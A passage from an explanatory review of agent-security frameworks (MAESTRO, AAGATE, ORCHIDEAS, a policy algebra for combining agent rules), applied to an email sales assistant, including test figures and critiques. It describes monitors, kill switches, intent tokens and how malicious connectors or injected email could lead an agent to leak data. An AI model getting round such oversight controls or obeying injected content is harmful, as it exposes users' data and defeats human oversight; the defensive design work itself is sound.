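- Map uses MAESTRO, a threat model from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. It divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the other agents it deals with, and looks for attacks that cross between them.
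- Measure uses OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System to score the severity of a problem, and a decision tree based on work at Carnegie Mellon University to choose a response.
- Manage uses the Cloud Security Alliance's guide to attacking one's own agents.

For the Govern function, the platform accepts only signed software and keeps records of important decisions. Every action that affects the outside world passes through one gateway, which checks and logs it. A second model reviews what high-risk agents plan to do, and a supervising agent can cut off their network access.

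The scoring can understate serious risks to the sales assistant. In one example, a supply chain problem scores 9.3 for general severity but only 1.0 for risks specific to agents, which gives a combined score of 5.0. The recommended response is to track the problem, patch it and notify the owner. A malicious connector like postmark-mcp might get the same response, and would keep copying email until the patch arrived.

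The platform also comes with tables that divide the work among ten roles, which is useful because many frameworks leave this vague. But one of the ten is the supervising agent itself, which is responsible for setting the conditions for human approval and for its own kill switch, although an executive remains accountable. A person should have both responsibilities, because a fault in the agent could also weaken the mechanism meant to stop it.

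Huang and colleagues use an open-source prototype and screenshots to show that these parts can be assembled. They report no attack tests and no measurements of the "millisecond kill-switch", so they have not shown whether the combination makes agents safer.

*The PBSAI Governance Ecosystem* (Willis, 2026) proposes a larger design with twelve areas of responsibility, also aligned with the AI RMF. Willis illustrates the design with two scenarios and leaves testing to future work.

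### ORCHIDEAS: an order for design decisions

Ken Huang, first author on the AAGATE paper, also wrote the guide to ORCHIDEAS, which divides the design of an agent into nine areas and uses MAESTRO to look for threats in each. The name is only a memory aid, and the design follows a different order. It begins with how much the agent may do alone, then moves through identity, data, the model's context, checks while the agent runs, human oversight, logging and testing, and ends with growth. Huang's reason is that early decisions determine what later ones can achieve. For example, software can't check whether an action fits the user's request if the request wasn't recorded.

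This order suits the sales assistant, whose design also began with a limit on what it could do on its own. On Huang's scale of autonomy, writing drafts is Level 0, where the agent recommends and a person acts. Replying automatically is Level 2, where the agent acts within a defined scope. Huang recommends Levels 1 and 2 for most agents whose actions have serious consequences.

Huang also recommends defining an agent's limits in terms of effects, because the agent may have several ways to cause the same effect. A rule against emailing confidential text would miss calendar invitations, which can also carry text to outsiders. The sales assistant should therefore have read-only access to the calendar.

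One of Huang's main proposals is an "intent token", a temporary record of what the user asked for. If an employee asks for a reply about meeting times, the token might allow one reply to one message within five minutes. Any other action would fail, whatever the incoming email contained. But a model turns the employee's words into the token, so a vague request could still produce a token that allows too much.

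Huang describes the whole approach as "secure by construction" and claims that untrusted content can't become an instruction without authorisation. But part of the design relies on labelling text by how much the model should trust it, and Huang admits that no model follows such labels perfectly. The claim is much stronger for the software that checks each tool call, because it runs outside the model. The guide is a detailed proposal with no deployment or test results.

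### A policy algebra for rules that meet at run time

A company may have one set of rules for all agents, and the sales department may add its own. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, define how software should combine them each time an agent acts. In this simplified example, both policies apply to the sales assistant:

| | Company policy | Sales policy | Combined policy |
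|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read mail, free times, reply, forward | Read mail, free times, reply, search contacts | Read mail, free times, reply |
| Daily budget | $50 | $20 | $20 |
| Approval of drafts | Not required | Required | Required |
| Log entries | Recipient, time | Recipient, message number | Recipient, time, message number |

The agent keeps only the tools that both policies allow and gets the smaller of the two budgets. If either policy requires approval or a log entry, so does the combined policy. Tripathi and colleagues prove that the combined policy is the least strict one that satisfies both. Similar rules apply when one agent delegates to another, and they resemble SP-047's rule for sub-agents.

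The algebra settles many conflicts between rules by choosing the stricter one, but this doesn't work for logging and privacy. Logging requirements only accumulate, so a privacy rule to record less can't cancel a rule to record more. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that safety and privacy rules may not fit on a single scale from loose to strict.

Unlike the work on AAGATE and ORCHIDEAS, this paper includes measurements. It compares its system with a simpler one that checks only the user's role and a list of approved tools. The test had 1,936 events, of which 842 broke a rule.

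| Measure | Roles and approved tools | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe events stopped or held | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Safe events stopped or held | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Median time for each check | 38 ms | 71 ms |
| Delegations that weakened security | 31 of 188 | 0 of 188 |

The improvement in the first row is large, but the system refused only 619 (73.5%) of the unsafe events outright. It held another 121 for human approval, and a tired reviewer might approve some of those. In another 58, it made the agent save its work before it ran out of money. The researchers also designed the test events themselves, so the results may not carry over to other companies.

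The last row shows how a test differs from a structural claim. The test result alone, 0 of 188, gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.6% on the true rate. The proof covers every delegation, tested or not, as long as the software applies the rules correctly and has accurate information.

The system failed most often when it lacked accurate information. Tripathi and colleagues found that 44 unsafe events got through because of problems such as mislabelled documents and incomplete tool descriptions. In the sales assistant, a rule against sending confidential calendar entries would fail if nobody had marked the entry as confidential. The `free_times` tool is safer because it never returns an entry's title, however the entry is labelled.

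Parts of the system are also unfinished, including logs that nobody can alter and approval queues for long-running work.

### Is this too much work?

Using five frameworks for one email assistant would duplicate some work. SP 800-53, OWASP's verification standard and SP-047 all cover logging, and a team that kept a separate record for each would waste a lot of time.

The company can avoid most of this by choosing one document for each kind of decision and keeping one record. The record's entry for the reply tool might include the attack, the OWASP category, the design, the control and the latest test result. An auditor and a developer can then use the same entry. Huang similarly notes that the controls companies need for regulatory compliance largely overlap with those they need for security. The company should add a second list of risks or a second control catalogue only if it adds something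 that matters for this agent.

The record also takes work to maintain. ATLAS changes monthly, but the sales team doesn't need to remap its assistant each time. It can check for relevant new techniques at its quarterly review, or sooner after a serious incident.

A small team should often use fewer frameworks. For example, a ten-person company with an assistant that drafts replies but can't send them could manage with a named owner, a written limit, one design pattern, an hour spent on OWASP's agentic list, and a modest test with hostile emails. It can leave out ATLAS and SP 800-53 unless a customer or regulator requires them. If the company buys a finished assistant, it can skip the design pattern and switch off the tools and data sources it doesn't need.

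The company should add more once the assistant can send messages without review, handles medical or financial records, or passes work to other agents. If it doesn't have the staff for that, it can limit the assistant to writing drafts, in line with OWASP's advice to reduce an agent's freedom until the existing controls are enough.
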